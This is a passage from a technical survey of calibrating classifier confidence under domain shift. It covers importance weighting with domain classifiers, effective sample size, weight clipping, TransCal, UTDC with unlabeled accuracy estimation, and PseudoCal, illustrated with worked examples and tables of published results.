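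The results with estimated weights are much less consistent. On Office-Home, weighting improved Platt scaling in eleven of the twelve pairs and tied in the other, but it improved temperature scaling in only six. Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, measured how much of the gap between calibrating on source data and calibrating on target labels a method closes. Weighted temperature scaling scored −3% on Office-Home, slightly worse than ignoring the shift. The gains for Platt scaling look better partly because, without weights, it was worse on average than no calibration.

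In Office-31, weighting helped on some pairs of domains and hurt on others. From DSLR to Amazon images, it lowered the ECE of Platt scaling from 27.8% to 6.0%, close to the 5.7% achieved with target labels. From Amazon to DSLR images, it raised the ECE from 8.2% to 12.5%, while the uncalibrated classifier had an ECE of 3.8%. Pampari and Ermon suggest that the domain classifier overfit because there were few DSLR images, and so produced poor weights. They also suggest that there may have been too few images to fit the calibrator, which may be why even calibrating with target labels gave an ECE of 10.5%.

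Park and colleagues got equally uneven results in similar tests with other classifiers. Weighting cut the ECE of temperature scaling from 36.9% to 7.7% when a classifier trained on USPS digits was applied to MNIST, but raised it from 12.2% to 15.9% in the opposite direction. Pampari and Ermon had seen an improvement in both directions. When the shift was from DSLR to Amazon images, temperature scaling fitted on source data raised the ECE from 35.1% to 66.2%, and weighting reduced it only to 65.9%. Park and colleagues found that weighting helped most when the target resembled the source but was more varied, as MNIST is compared with USPS.

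## Estimating the weights and keeping them bounded

Weighting worked much better for Pampari and Ermon when they knew the true weights than when they had to estimate them. In practice the weights are always unknown. One could sort the homework helper's questions into arithmetic and history by hand, but most differences between two sets of questions are harder to categorize. The usual solution is to train a domain classifier and convert its output into weights.

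### From a classifier to a weight

Label every source input 0 and every target input 1, and train a classifier that outputs probabilities, such as logistic regression, to predict the label. This takes no grading, because we already know which domain each input came from. Write c(x) for the classifier's probability that input x is from the target, and ρ for the share of target inputs in its training data. By Bayes' rule,

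c(x) / (1 − c(x)) = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] · [P_t(x) / P_s(x)].

The last fraction is the importance weight, so

w(x) = [(1 − ρ) / ρ] · [c(x) / (1 − c(x))].

The factor (1 − ρ) / ρ corrects for unequal sample sizes. Suppose the homework helper has 100 graded source questions and 400 ungraded target questions, so ρ is 0.8 and the factor is 0.25. Of the 200 arithmetic questions in the combined set, 120 are from the target. A good classifier therefore outputs c = 0.6 for arithmetic, and the weight is 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375. Of the 300 history questions, 280 are from the target, so c ≈ 0.933 and the weight is 0.25 × 14 = 3.5. These are the same weights as before.

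Leaving out the factor would make every weight four times as large. That wouldn't change the fitted temperature, because the weighted log loss divides by the total weight, but it would matter to anyone who caps the weights at a fixed value.

The formula gives accurate weights only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, and when c is near 1, small errors in c cause large errors in the weight. With equal numbers of source and target inputs, c = 0.90 gives a weight of 9 and c = 0.99 gives a weight of 99. Park and colleagues therefore apply temperature scaling to the domain classifier before computing any weights. This is an ordinary calibration problem, since we already know whether each input came from the source or the target.

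Overfitting is a bigger danger, and Pampari and Ermon suspected that it caused some of their poor results. A classifier that fits chance features becomes far too confident and gives source examples very small weights. A standard precaution is cross-fitting, which splits the inputs into, say, five parts and computes the weights in each part with a classifier trained on the other four.

Two checks on the result need no grades. The true weights average exactly 1 over the source, because multiplying P_s(x) by w(x) and summing over x gives the sum of P_t(x). Weighting should also make the source resemble the target in every property h of the inputs:

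E_s[w(X) · h(X)] = E_t[h(X)].

For example, h could be the length of the question or the model's raw confidence. If the weighted source questions average 40 words and the target questions average 60, something is wrong with the weights. Matching on a few properties doesn't prove that the weights are right, but comparing them is an easy way to catch errors. Many implementations also divide the weights by their average, which guarantees that the first check passes.

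### What the classifier gets to see

The classifier can't take in a question directly. It works from some representation r(x), a list of numbers that summarizes the input, and what it estimates is the density ratio of the summary:

P_t(r) / P_s(r) = E_s[w(X) | r(X) = r].

The right side is the average of the full weights over all source inputs that share the summary. Averaging evens out extreme values, so a coarser summary gives steadier weights. However, it also requires the stronger assumption that, among inputs with the same summary, scores and grades follow the same distribution in both domains.

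In the earlier variant of the homework example, ancient history (30% right) makes up half of the source's history questions but 90% of the target's, and modern history (70% right) makes up the rest. A classifier that distinguishes the two periods gives ancient history a weight of 6.3 and modern history a weight of 0.7, and the weighted accuracy is 0.51, which is correct. Reducing each question to its subject turns this covariate shift into conditional shift, because accuracy on history questions differs between the source and the target. A classifier given only the subject assigns all history questions a weight of 3.5, and the weighted accuracy is 0.62, which is 11 points too high.

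Researchers have tried several representations:

- **Word counts.** Afrin and Shihab used TF-IDF, which counts words and pairs of adjacent words and plays down those that occur in most texts. It is simple and needs no other model, but it picks up any difference in vocabulary, including ones unrelated to correctness, such as British spelling.
- **Sentence embeddings.** A separate language model turns each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists.
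- **Hidden features.** These are the values inside the model under study, usually from one of its last layers. Pampari and Ermon and Park and colleagues used them for image classifiers.
- **Scores.** The classifier sees only the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, use sentence embeddings because they consider it infeasible to estimate density ratios from raw text. Their goal is conformal prediction, which outputs a set of answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, but the weights are the same as for calibration. Even embeddings typically have 384 to 1,024 dimensions, and Lin and colleagues point out that the ratios can become badly unbalanced when the shift is large. Standard weighted conformal prediction also gives the new question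 a weight. If that weight is much larger than those of the graded examples, the method returns every possible answer, which is certain to include the right one but is no use to the user. Lin and colleagues replace the new question's weight with a fixed value, by default the largest weight among the graded examples.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, by Correia and Louizos (2025), reports that density ratios were hard to learn from the inputs themselves and that using the classifier's score vectors worked better. The gains were still modest. On slightly corrupted photographs, prediction sets meant to contain the correct label 90% of the time contained it 78.7% of the time without weights and 84.0% with them. On the most heavily corrupted photographs, weighting raised the figure from 29.8% to 48.2%. On wildlife camera pictures, it raised the figure only from 79.6%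 to 80.3%.

Estimating the weights from only a single confidence score removes much of their benefit, because every example with the same score then has the same weight. Weighting can then help only a calibrator that is too simple to fit the reliability curve. In the homework example, every score is 0.85, so every weight would be 1. A full score vector retains more information, because two questions with the same top probability can differ in how the rest is spread over the other answers.

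### What large weights cost

Even perfect weights have a cost, because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the result. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that a weighted sample is worth:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

For the homework helper's 100 graded questions, the weights sum to 80 × 0.375 + 20 × 3.5 = 100 and their squares sum to 256.25, so n_eff is about 39. The standard error of the weighted accuracy is about 8 percentage points, roughly the same as with 39 graded target questions. With 100 graded target questions, it would be about 5 points.

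If only 2% of the source questions are about history, the weights become 0.31 for arithmetic and 35 for history, and n_eff falls to about 4. The two history questions carry 70% of the total weight. The standard error is about 25 points, so the estimate is almost worthless even though the weights are exact.

The theory explains this in terms of how different the two domains are. Let L be the loss on an example, with values between 0 and M. The variance of a weighted average over n source examples satisfies

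Var ≤ (1/n) · E_s[w² L²] ≤ (M²/n) · E_s[w²] = (M²/n) · d₂,

where

d₂ = Σₓ P_t(x)² / P_s(x).

The first step holds because a variance is at most the mean square, and the second replaces the loss with its largest value. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) gives this proof for reinforcement learning, which uses the same weights to estimate one policy's performance from data collected with another. The quantity d₂ is a form of the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, and d₂ equals 1 when they are identical. Since the weights average 1, their variance is exactly d₂ − 1, a result that *Reward-Free Policy Space Compression for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to a 2010 paper by Cortes and colleagues. In the homework example, d₂ = 0.09/0.8 + 0.49/0.2 ≈ 2.56, and dividing 100 by 2.56 gives the effective sample size of 39.

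Pampari and Ermon apply a more general bound from that 2010 paper, *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, to calibration. For a loss between 0 and 1 with a target average of R, the variance of the weighted loss on a single example is at most

d_{α+1} · R^(1 − 1/α) − R², with d_{α+1} = [Σₓ P_t(x)^(α+1) / P_s(x)^α]^(1/α).

Setting α to 1 gives the bound d₂ − R². As α grows, d_{α+1} approaches the largest weight U, and the bound approaches U · R − R², which is often tighter when the loss is small. The homework helper's weighted calibrator has a Brier score of 0.236, so its bound is 2.51 at α = 1 and 0.77 in the limit of large α. Both are conservative, since the actual variance is about 0.15. These bounds cover the Brier score but not the log loss, which has no upper limit unless the scores stay away from 0 and 1.

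The divergence also shows why raw text is so difficult. If an input consists of independent features, its d₂ is the product of theirs. Suppose each feature has a d₂ of only 1.1, which alone would reduce the effective sample size by about 9%. With 50 such features, d₂ is about 117, and 1,000 graded examples give an effective sample size below 9. Most of those features may have nothing to do with correctness, but they will still affect the weights if the classifier is trained on them.

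### Where the source has no examples

Suppose 20% of the target questions are about chemistry and the source has none. The remaining 80% are arithmetic and history in the same 30 to 70 ratio as before. Support overlap fails, and a better domain classifier can't fix this because there are no graded chemistry questions to weight.

The weighted accuracy is still 0.62, but it now covers only 80% of the target. Accuracy on the whole target could be anywhere from 0.50, if the helper gets every chemistry question wrong, to 0.70, if it gets them all right. Collecting more ungraded questions won't narrow that range. The domain classifier can find the chemistry questions, because c(x) will be close to 1 for them, and a human could then grade a few.

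When the domains don't overlap at all, c(x) is close to 0 for every source example, so all the weights are tiny. Dividing them by their average makes them average 1, but their relative sizes depend on quirks of the classifier.

A gap can also arise by chance. If 2% of source questions are about history, about 13% of random samples of 100 questions will contain none. All the weights in such a sample are equal, so the effective sample size is 100, the maximum, but the weighted accuracy is about 0.90 instead of 0.62. Effective sample size measures only how uneven the weights are within the sample, so it can be high even when the weights are useless, as Afrin and Shihab found with language models.

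### Capping and flattening

The simplest way to deal with a huge weight is clipping, which lowers every weight above a cap to the cap. Afrin and Shihab set the cap at the 95th percentile of the weights and then divided the weights by their average. Another option is flattening, which raises every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and setting λ = 0 makes them all 1.

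Both methods make the estimate steadier but pull it toward the unweighted source value. The table shows this for the difficult case, a sample with 98 arithmetic questions and 2 history questions. The true accuracy on the target is 0.62.

| Treatment | Share of weight on history | Expected weighted accuracy | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.62 | 4 |
| Cap at 10 | 40% | 0.74 | 12 |
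| Flatten, λ = 0.5 | 18% | 0.83 | 44 |
| Cap at 95th percentile | 2% | 0.89 | 100 |

The percentile cap removes the weighting completely. Only 2% of the examples have large weights, so the 95th percentile is the weight of an arithmetic question. A cap limits absurd weights from a bad classifier, but it also limits correct weights on the rare examples that weighting relies on. Fitting the calibrator with several caps is a useful check, because a temperature that changes a lot between them depends on a handful of examples.

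### Early attempts to control the error

Several groups worked on this problem in 2020, mostly with image classifiers. Park and colleagues asked how much a faulty domain classifier can harm the calibrator. Write ŵ and ĉ for the estimated weight and classifier output, and w and c for the true ones. The loss L is a squared error between 0 and 1, and the training data has equal numbers of source and target inputs. The argument runs as follows:

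1. Split the target loss into a part one can compute and an error:
 E_t[L] = E_s[ŵL] + E_s[(w − ŵ)L].
2. The error is at most ½E_s[L] + ½E_s[(w − ŵ)²].
3. Since w = c / (1 − c), the difference w − ŵ equals (c − ĉ) / [(1 − c)(1 − ĉ)].
4. If no weight exceeds U, then 1 − c and 1 − ĉ are both at least 1 / (1 + U). Therefore (w − ŵ)² ≤ (1 + U)⁴ · (c − ĉ)².

Putting this together gives

E_t[L] ≤ E_s[(ŵ + ½)L] + (1 + U)⁴ · (B − B*),

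where B is the domain classifier's Brier score and B* is the lowest that any classifier could achieve. Because the calibration error can't exceed E_t[L], the bound covers it too.

The factor (1 + U)⁴ is about 410 in the basic homework example, where U is 3.5, and about 1.7 million when the largest weight is 35. Even with a factor of 410, a domain classifier whose Brier score is just 0.01 above the minimum would add 4.1 to the bound, although the loss can't exceed 1. The bound is too loose to be useful as a guarantee, but it shows why it helps to keep the largest weight small.

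Park and colleagues fit the calibrator by minimizing the first term of the bound, so each example gets a weight of ŵ + ½. The added ½ mixes some of the unweighted source data back in. For the homework helper, these weights would give an accuracy estimate of 0.69, between the correct 0.62 and the source's 0.82.

To keep the weights small, they also tried adversarial feature alignment. They trained one network to extract features from the images, a second to predict the label from those features, and a third to tell source features from target features. They trained the first network to make the second more accurate and the third less accurate. Once the features looked similar in both domains, they froze the first network and retrained the third as the domain classifier. This goes further than fitting a calibrator, since they also used the new features to compute new confidence scores for the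 original classifier's answers.

The table shows the average ECE on the target in percent over ten runs. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

| Source → target | No calibration | Temperature: source | Temperature: weighted | Temperature: aligned and weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| USPS → MNIST | 42.4 | 36.9 | 7.7 | 10.6 |
| MNIST → USPS | 21.3 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 10.9 |
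| SVHN → MNIST | 33.9 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 21.6 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 60.0 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 8.6 |
| DSLR → Amazon | 35.1 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 21.3 |

Using weights alone worsened calibration in both shifts away from MNIST. Combining weights with alignment beat ordinary temperature scaling in all five shifts, but sometimes nearly all of the improvement came from alignment. For example, in the shift from DSLR to Amazon images, alignment without weights already gave an ECE of 21.4%.

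The weights were also unstable. Park and colleagues estimated them ten times from the same data and got very different values for the same images. On the shift from MNIST to SVHN, the combined method's ECE had a standard deviation of 5.6 points across runs. Park and colleagues suggest that few MNIST images were relevant to SVHN's house numbers, so a bad estimate for those few had a large effect.

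Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, introduced TransCal, the weighted-ECE method mentioned earlier. They argue that normalizing the weights still lets a few examples dominate, and that the right cap differs from task to task. TransCal instead flattens the weights,

w̃ᵢ = ŵᵢ^λ,

and chooses λ together with the temperature. On one shift, from artworks to photographs, it chose λ = 0.67, which turns a weight of 40 into about 12. This does lower the largest weight, but choosing λ this way is questionable. The method picks the λ that makes the estimated error smallest, which need not be the λ that makes the estimate most accurate. A small λ brings back the source, where a low error is easy to achieve.

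TransCal reduces variance with control variates, a standard statistical technique. Suppose u is a noisy estimate and t is another quantity from the same sample whose true average τ is known. If t comes out too high, and u tends to be high whenever t is, then u is probably too high as well. The corrected estimate is

u* = u + η(t − τ), with η = −Cov(u, t) / Var(t),

which never has a higher variance than u if one knows η exactly. TransCal applies this twice. With E for the estimated calibration error and L_w̃ for the weighted loss, the first correction uses the weights, whose average should be 1:

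E* = E − [Cov(L_w̃, w̃) / Var(w̃)] · (average of w̃ − 1).

For example, if a sample of the homework questions happened to have 25 history questions instead of 20, the average weight would be 1.16, and the correction would allow for the surplus. The second correction uses the grades. Their average should equal the average confidence if the model is calibrated on the source:

E** = E* − [Cov(L*_w̃, r) / Var(r)] · (accuracy − average confidence),

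where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and L*_w̃ is the loss after the first correction. Neither known average is quite right. Flattened weights average less than 1 (0.86 in the homework example with λ = 0.5), and the model may not be calibrated on the source.

Even so, TransCal did well in the tests reported in its paper. On nine shifts between the Office-Home image styles, the average ECE was 26.8% before calibration, 16.8% with ordinary temperature scaling and 13.5% with TransCal. Park and colleagues' method gave 19.8%, worse than ordinary temperature scaling, which ignores the shift. Temperature scaling with target labels gave 6.2%. TransCal's ECE was 18.6% without the variance correction and 14.5% without the flattening, so the variance correction mattered more.

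TransCal also worked on text. For classifiers of Amazon product reviews moved between books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, it reduced the average ECE from 9.2% with ordinary temperature scaling to 5.9%. But for the move from books to DVDs, it raised the ECE from 5.9% to 8.0%.

### Lowering confidence on unfamiliar inputs

The density ratio can also adjust the confidence on each new input directly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) do this in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration under Domain Shift*. They set up a game in which the predictor tries to minimize its log loss on the target while an adversary chooses the labels to maximize it. The adversary's labels must agree with the source data on certain averages, and otherwise it is free to do its worst. The best strategy for the predictor has the form

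P(y | x) ∝ exp( [P_s(x) / P_t(x)] · z_y(x) ),

where z_y(x) is the logit for label y. This amounts to temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input, T(x) = w(x). Inputs that are common in the target but rare in the source get a high temperature, which pushes their probabilities toward uniform.

Wang, Liu and colleagues train the image classifier and the domain classifier together, so their method involves retraining the model. They tested it on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for a standard image classifier. On the images that people found hardest to match to their labels, the calibration error was 0.262 with temperature scaling and 0.013 with their method. They caution that the density ratios the method learns don't necessarily match the true ones.

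This approach also treats unfamiliar inputs as difficult, though they may not be. Applied directly to the homework helper's score of 0.85, the formula gives 0.62 for history and 0.99 for arithmetic, while the true accuracies are 0.50 and 0.90. It adjusts both scores in the right direction, but only because history happens to be the harder subject. If the helper were better at history than at arithmetic, the formula would still give the same numbers.

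### What aligned features can hide

Feature alignment can turn covariate shift into conditional shift, even though it seems to solve the overlap problem by moving the two domains closer together. Pampari and Ermon used domain-adapted features in some of their experiments to bring the domains closer.

Suppose the aligned features still separate the source's subjects, with 80% of source questions in an "arithmetic" region and 20% in a "history" region. For the features to have the same distribution in both domains, 80% of the target questions must land in the arithmetic region too. Only 30% of the target is arithmetic, so history questions making up another 50% of the target have to go there with them. Accuracy in that region is 0.90 in the source, but in the target it is at most

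(0.3 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50) / 0.8 = 0.65.

The domain classifier now does no better than chance, so every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is 100. The weighted accuracy is 0.82, the same as with no correction for the shift. Training doesn't reveal the problem, because the training objective measures only how well the features predict the source labels and how alike the domains look.

Alignment is harmless when the differences it removes are unrelated to correctness. If one set of photographs shows mugs on a white background and the other shows them on desks, features that ignore the background lose nothing useful. Unlabeled inputs don't show whether the differences are unrelated to correctness. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared the density ratio of the features alone with the ratio of features and labels together, which are equal if covariate shift holds in feature space. They found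 a gap at the start of training that narrowed as their model trained on its own confident predictions, and concluded that covariate shift may not hold at first. Measuring the true gap requires target labels.

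## Fitting the temperature on the target inputs

Weighted temperature scaling uses the target inputs only to train a domain classifier, and still fits the temperature on source examples. Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy*, object that this wastes the target data. Measuring a model's confidence on the target inputs doesn't require labels, so they propose to estimate only the accuracy, which does.

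They also found a case that weighting could not have fixed. For a shift from artworks to clip art in Office-Home, they sorted the source images by how similar the domain classifier rated them to target images, and split them into five equal groups. The network was about equally accurate on all five, so the covariance between weight and correctness in the earlier formula was close to zero, and giving more weight to the target-like images barely changes the average accuracy. But the network was less accurate on the actual clip art. Afrin and Shihab had a different problem with language-model judges, where the weights were nearly uniform, so weighting changed nothing.

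Penso and Goldberger conclude that the assumption behind importance weighting is wrong, but a result from one shift doesn't justify so strong a conclusion. They had also adapted their networks to the target by adversarial feature alignment, which can keep the domain classifier from detecting differences in difficulty and so may have put weighting at a disadvantage.

### Matching confidence to an estimated accuracy

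Their method, Unsupervised Target Domain Calibration (UTDC), relies on the fact that ECE requires only the accuracy of each bin, not a grade for each answer. They use adaptive ECE, a variant in which every bin holds the same number of answers. The method has five steps:

1. Compute the accuracy A_s on the graded source examples, and estimate the target accuracy Â_t without labels.
2. Sort the source answers by confidence into M equal-sized bins, and compute the accuracy aₘ in each.
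3. Multiply every bin's accuracy by the same ratio to get an estimate for the target:
 âₘ = aₘ · Â_t / A_s
4. Sort the target answers by confidence into M equal-sized bins. For a candidate temperature T, compute the average confidence cₘ(T) in each.
5. Choose the T that minimizes the estimated adaptive ECE:
 (1/M) Σₘ |âₘ − cₘ(T)|

Suppose an app that identifies birds has graded answers for daytime photographs (the source), and people start sending in photographs taken at dusk (the target). With two bins, the app's source accuracy is 0.95 in the more confident half and 0.80 in the other, or 0.875 overall. The estimated accuracy at dusk is 0.70, so the ratio of target to source accuracy is 0.8. Multiplying each source bin's accuracy by this ratio gives estimated accuracies of 0.76 and 0.64 in the two target bins.

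To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every dusk photograph in the upper half scores 0.96 and every one in the lower half scores 0.85. The best temperature, fitted without labels for any of the dusk photographs, is 2.76. It turns these scores into 0.76 and 0.65.

The table shows how T changes when the true accuracy at dusk is 0.70 but the estimate is wrong. The last row uses the unadjusted source accuracy.

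| Estimated accuracy | Fitted T | Average confidence at dusk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5.08 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 (correct) | 2.76 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 1.68 | 0.80 |
| 0.875 (source accuracy) | 1.25 | 0.86 |

If the estimate is too high, T is too low and the app stays overconfident. An estimate that is ten points too low raises T by 2.3, while one that is ten points too high lowers it by only 1.1. The average confidence is off by roughly the same amount in both cases.

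Step 3 can cause errors even when the estimate is exact. Suppose the accuracy at dusk is 0.90 in the upper half and 0.50 in the lower half. The overall accuracy is still 0.70, so UTDC picks the same temperature, 2.76, and the two bins are off by 0.14 and 0.15 in opposite directions. Penso and Goldberger support the assumption of a constant ratio with a plot of accuracy by bin for one shift, from clip art to product photos.

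### Estimating accuracy without labels

UTDC doesn't assume covariate shift, but it needs a good estimate of target accuracy, and every way of estimating accuracy without labels relies on some assumption about the shift.

The simplest estimator is Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced. It picks a threshold t so that the share of source answers scoring below t equals the source error rate:

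P_s(S < t) = 1 − A_s

The estimated target accuracy is then the share of target answers that score at least t:

Â_t = P_t(S ≥ t)

For example, if the model gets 80% of the source questions right, t is the score that 20% of the source answers fall below. If 35% of the target answers fall below t, the estimated target accuracy is 65%. The individual scores don't have to be calibrated, but the share of answers below t has to match the error rate on the target questions too. In tests on image and text classifiers, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. ATC can't detect a change that makes answers wrong without changing their scores, such as a rise in the price of a stamp.

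Penso and Goldberger mostly used a different estimator, by Deng and Zheng. It makes 50 altered copies of the source data by cropping, flipping, blurring and otherwise transforming the images. The labels stay the same, so the network's accuracy on each copy is known. The estimator then measures how far each copy has moved from the original, using the means and variances of its features, and fits a straight line that predicts accuracy from distance. Applying this line to the target's distance from the source gives the target's estimated accuracy. This assumes that a real shift lowers accuracy as much as an artificial one of the same size. Garg and colleagues warn that the relation between distance and accuracy can vary a lot between kinds of shift.

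The third estimator, Projection Norm, labels the target inputs with the model's own predictions and trains a new model on these labeled inputs. It predicts a higher error the further the new model's parameters are from the original's.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no estimator can work for every kind of shift. Even unlimited source examples and target inputs determine the target accuracy only if one's assumptions allow just one P_t(y | x). They illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves, and the flu assistant is another example. Suppose half the people asking in the source have the flu. Of those with the flu, 90% mention a fever, compared with 30% of those without it. The assistant answers "yes" to anyone who mentions a fever and "no" to everyone else, and is right 80% of the time.

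In the target, 78% of people mention a fever. Under label shift, 80% now have the flu, and the accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86. Under covariate shift, "yes" is still right for 75% of people with a fever and "no" for 87.5% of those without, so the accuracy is 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.875 ≈ 0.78. The inputs are identical in the two cases, so no estimator can be right in both.

### Results for UTDC

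Penso and Goldberger tested UTDC on Office-Home, Office-31 and two larger collections, VisDA and DomainNet. In VisDA, the shift is from computer-generated pictures to real photographs in 12 classes. DomainNet includes sketches, paintings and photographs. The table gives the adaptive ECE in percent, averaged over three ways of adapting the network to the target and over the shifts they tested (nine in Office-Home, six each in Office-31 and DomainNet, and one in VisDA).

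| Data set | No calibration | Temp.: source | Park and colleagues | TransCal | UTDC | UTDC, true accuracy | Temp.: target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 28.4 | 15.3 | 23.2 | 25.7 | 8.7 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| Office-31 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| VisDA | 31.6 | 22.9 | 23.3 | 38.7 | 7.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| DomainNet | 16.7 | 10.9 | 11.8 | 24.4 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 1.3 |

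UTDC has an advantage here because it minimizes an estimate of the quantity that the table reports. The Brier score on Office-Home gives the same ranking but smaller differences. With one of the adaptation methods, the score was 0.74 without calibration, 0.65 with temperature scaling on the source, 0.62 with UTDC and 0.61 with target labels.

The differences in temperature explain most of the improvement. For that same adaptation method, the average temperature was 1.87 when fitted on the source, 1.57 with TransCal and 2.50 with UTDC, while the best value, determined from the target labels, was 2.86. In *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, Penso (2025) reports that UTDC with the true accuracy gave 2.56. On the shift from artworks to clip art, Park and colleagues' method gave a temperature of 0.57 when the best was 3.61, which made an overconfident network even more confident.

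TransCal performs much worse here than in its own paper, where it beat ordinary temperature scaling on Office-Home with an average ECE of 13.5%. Penso and Goldberger used the published code and the same set-up, but their Office-Home averages for TransCal ranged from 22% to 30%. The method is evidently sensitive to details of the network or the data.

They also describe UTDC as better than the earlier methods on every task, which holds for the averages in the table but not for every shift. With one adaptation method, the shift from product photos to ordinary photographs gave an adaptive ECE of 15.9% without calibration, 10.9% with source temperature scaling and 18.6% with UTDC. Replacing UTDC's accuracy estimate with the true accuracy reduced its error only to 12.6%, whereas using target labels reduced it to 1.2%. Most of UTDC's error on this shift therefore comes from something other than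 the accuracy estimate, probably from scaling every bin by the same ratio.

On VisDA, the estimate was the main problem. The next table gives each estimator's average error in percentage points and the adaptive ECE that UTDC achieved with that estimator.

| Estimator | Office-Home | VisDA | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on altered images | 3.3 → 8.7 | 5.0 → 7.8 | 3.1 → 7.2 |
| ATC | 5.1 → 10.1 | 3.5 → 5.7 | 4.3 → 8.0 |
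| Projection Norm | 6.3 → 11.6 | 6.3 → 10.2 | 5.9 → 8.6 |
| True accuracy | 0 → 6.2 | 0 → 2.3 | 0 → 5.8 |

In each collection, a more accurate estimator gave better calibration. Even the worst of the three beat source temperature scaling on average, so UTDC's accuracy estimate can be off by several points and still work better than assuming that accuracy hasn't dropped.

### Making up the missing labels

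Another approach is to invent labels for the target inputs and then fit the temperature as usual. An early version is unsupervised temperature scaling, by Mozafari, Gomes and Gagné (2019), in *A Novel Unsupervised Post-Processing Calibration Method for DNNs*. It counts each target image as an example of every class k, with a weight Wₖ(x), and minimizes

−Σᵢ Σₖ Wₖ(xᵢ) · ln pₖ(xᵢ; T).

An image's weight is 1 for the class the model predicts. For any other class, the weight is the odds of that class, so an image with a 20% probability of being a dog gets a weight of 0.25 for "dog". Before computing the odds, the method rescales the model's outputs with one extra parameter, chosen so that the total weights match the known share of each class as closely as possible. This assumes that the shares are the same in the target as in the source.

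Without any domain shift, the method lowered the log loss of all twelve classifiers that Mozafari and colleagues tried, though using real labels always lowered it more. One classifier's loss fell from 1.244 to 1.064, close to the 1.047 achieved with labels. Another's fell only from 0.290 to 0.285, compared with 0.222 with labels. The method also gave better Brier scores than source temperature scaling when they rotated the target images, shifted them or added noise.

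The weakness is that class shares are poor evidence of accuracy. If a model mistakes ten cats for dogs and ten dogs for cats, the errors cancel out in the class totals.

Taking the model's predictions as the labels counts every answer as correct, so T falls toward zero and every confidence approaches 1. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2024) test this in *Pseudo-Calibration* on a shift from ImageNet photographs to sketches, where the network was right 34.3% of the time. The ECE rose from 34.7% to 65.7%, which is the share of wrong answers.

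Their own method, PseudoCal, creates a labeled set that includes mistakes:

1. Take two target images, xᵢ and xⱼ, that the model assigns to different classes.
2. Blend them pixel by pixel: x = 0.65 · xᵢ + 0.35 · xⱼ.
3. Label the blend with the class that the model predicted for xᵢ.
4. Run the model on the blend. Its answer counts as correct if it matches that label.
5. Repeat for many pairs, fit T to the blends by minimizing log loss, and apply it to the real target images.

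The reasoning is that a model makes most of its mistakes on images near the boundary between two classes. If blending doesn't change the prediction, the original image was probably far from any boundary and the prediction was probably right. If it does, the image was probably close to a boundary, where mistakes are common.

Hu and colleagues explain when this gives the right temperature by splitting the log loss on the target into two parts:

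L(T) = (N_correct / N) · (average loss on correct answers) + (N_wrong / N) · (average loss on wrong answers)

Correct answers push the fitted temperature down, and wrong answers push it up. The blends therefore give the right temperature if they have the same share of wrong answers as the real images and similar logits. Matching the share alone isn't enough. Suppose a two-class model is right on 70% of both the blends and the real images, but its confidence is 0.8 on the blends, because they look odd, and 0.9 on the real images. A temperature of 1.64 lowers the confidence on the blends to the correct 0.7, but lowers it on the real images only to 0.79, which is 9 points too high.

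The share of wrong answers also depends on the mixing ratio. Near 0.5, the blends become ambiguous and the model gets more of them wrong, which raises T. Near 1, the method reduces to using the model's own predictions. Choosing a ratio therefore amounts to guessing the model's accuracy on the target inputs. Ratios between 0.6 and 0.8 worked best, and Hu and colleagues used 0.65 in all their main experiments, but no theory shows why 0.65 should give the right guess.

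Averaged over six adaptation methods, PseudoCal had an ECE of 5.2% on Office-Home and 2.8% on DomainNet. Source temperature scaling had 9.5% and 9.2%, and calibrating with target labels gave 2.2% and 1.3%. PseudoCal needs no source data, which helps when the source is private. These numbers aren't directly comparable with those for UTDC because the networks were different. On Office-Home, the average error before calibration was 17.1% in the PseudoCal tests and 28.4% in Penso and Goldberger's.

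PseudoCal depends on blending images from different predicted classes. On the shift from ImageNet to sketches, it reduced the ECE to 8.4%, compared with 45.5% when the blended images came from the same predicted class.

PseudoCal fails when the model's predictions contain almost no information about the classes. Hu and colleagues calibrated one network at several stages of its training. PseudoCal raised the ECE from 7.7% to 34.9% when the network's accuracy was 11%, but cut it from 22.3% to 3.7% when accuracy was 49%. They also found that PseudoCal can slightly worsen the calibration of a model that is already well calibrated, as it did on some shifts to DSLR photographs.

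*DA-Cal* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to image segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel. A small extra network sets a temperature for each pixel, and training adjusts these temperatures through the soft labels the model gives to target images.

### Making equal scores mean the same thing

Dong and colleagues change the model with an expectation consistency loss instead of fitting a temperature. The loss trains the model to meet their condition for a harmless shift, which is that inputs with the same score should be equally easy, on average, in the source and the target.

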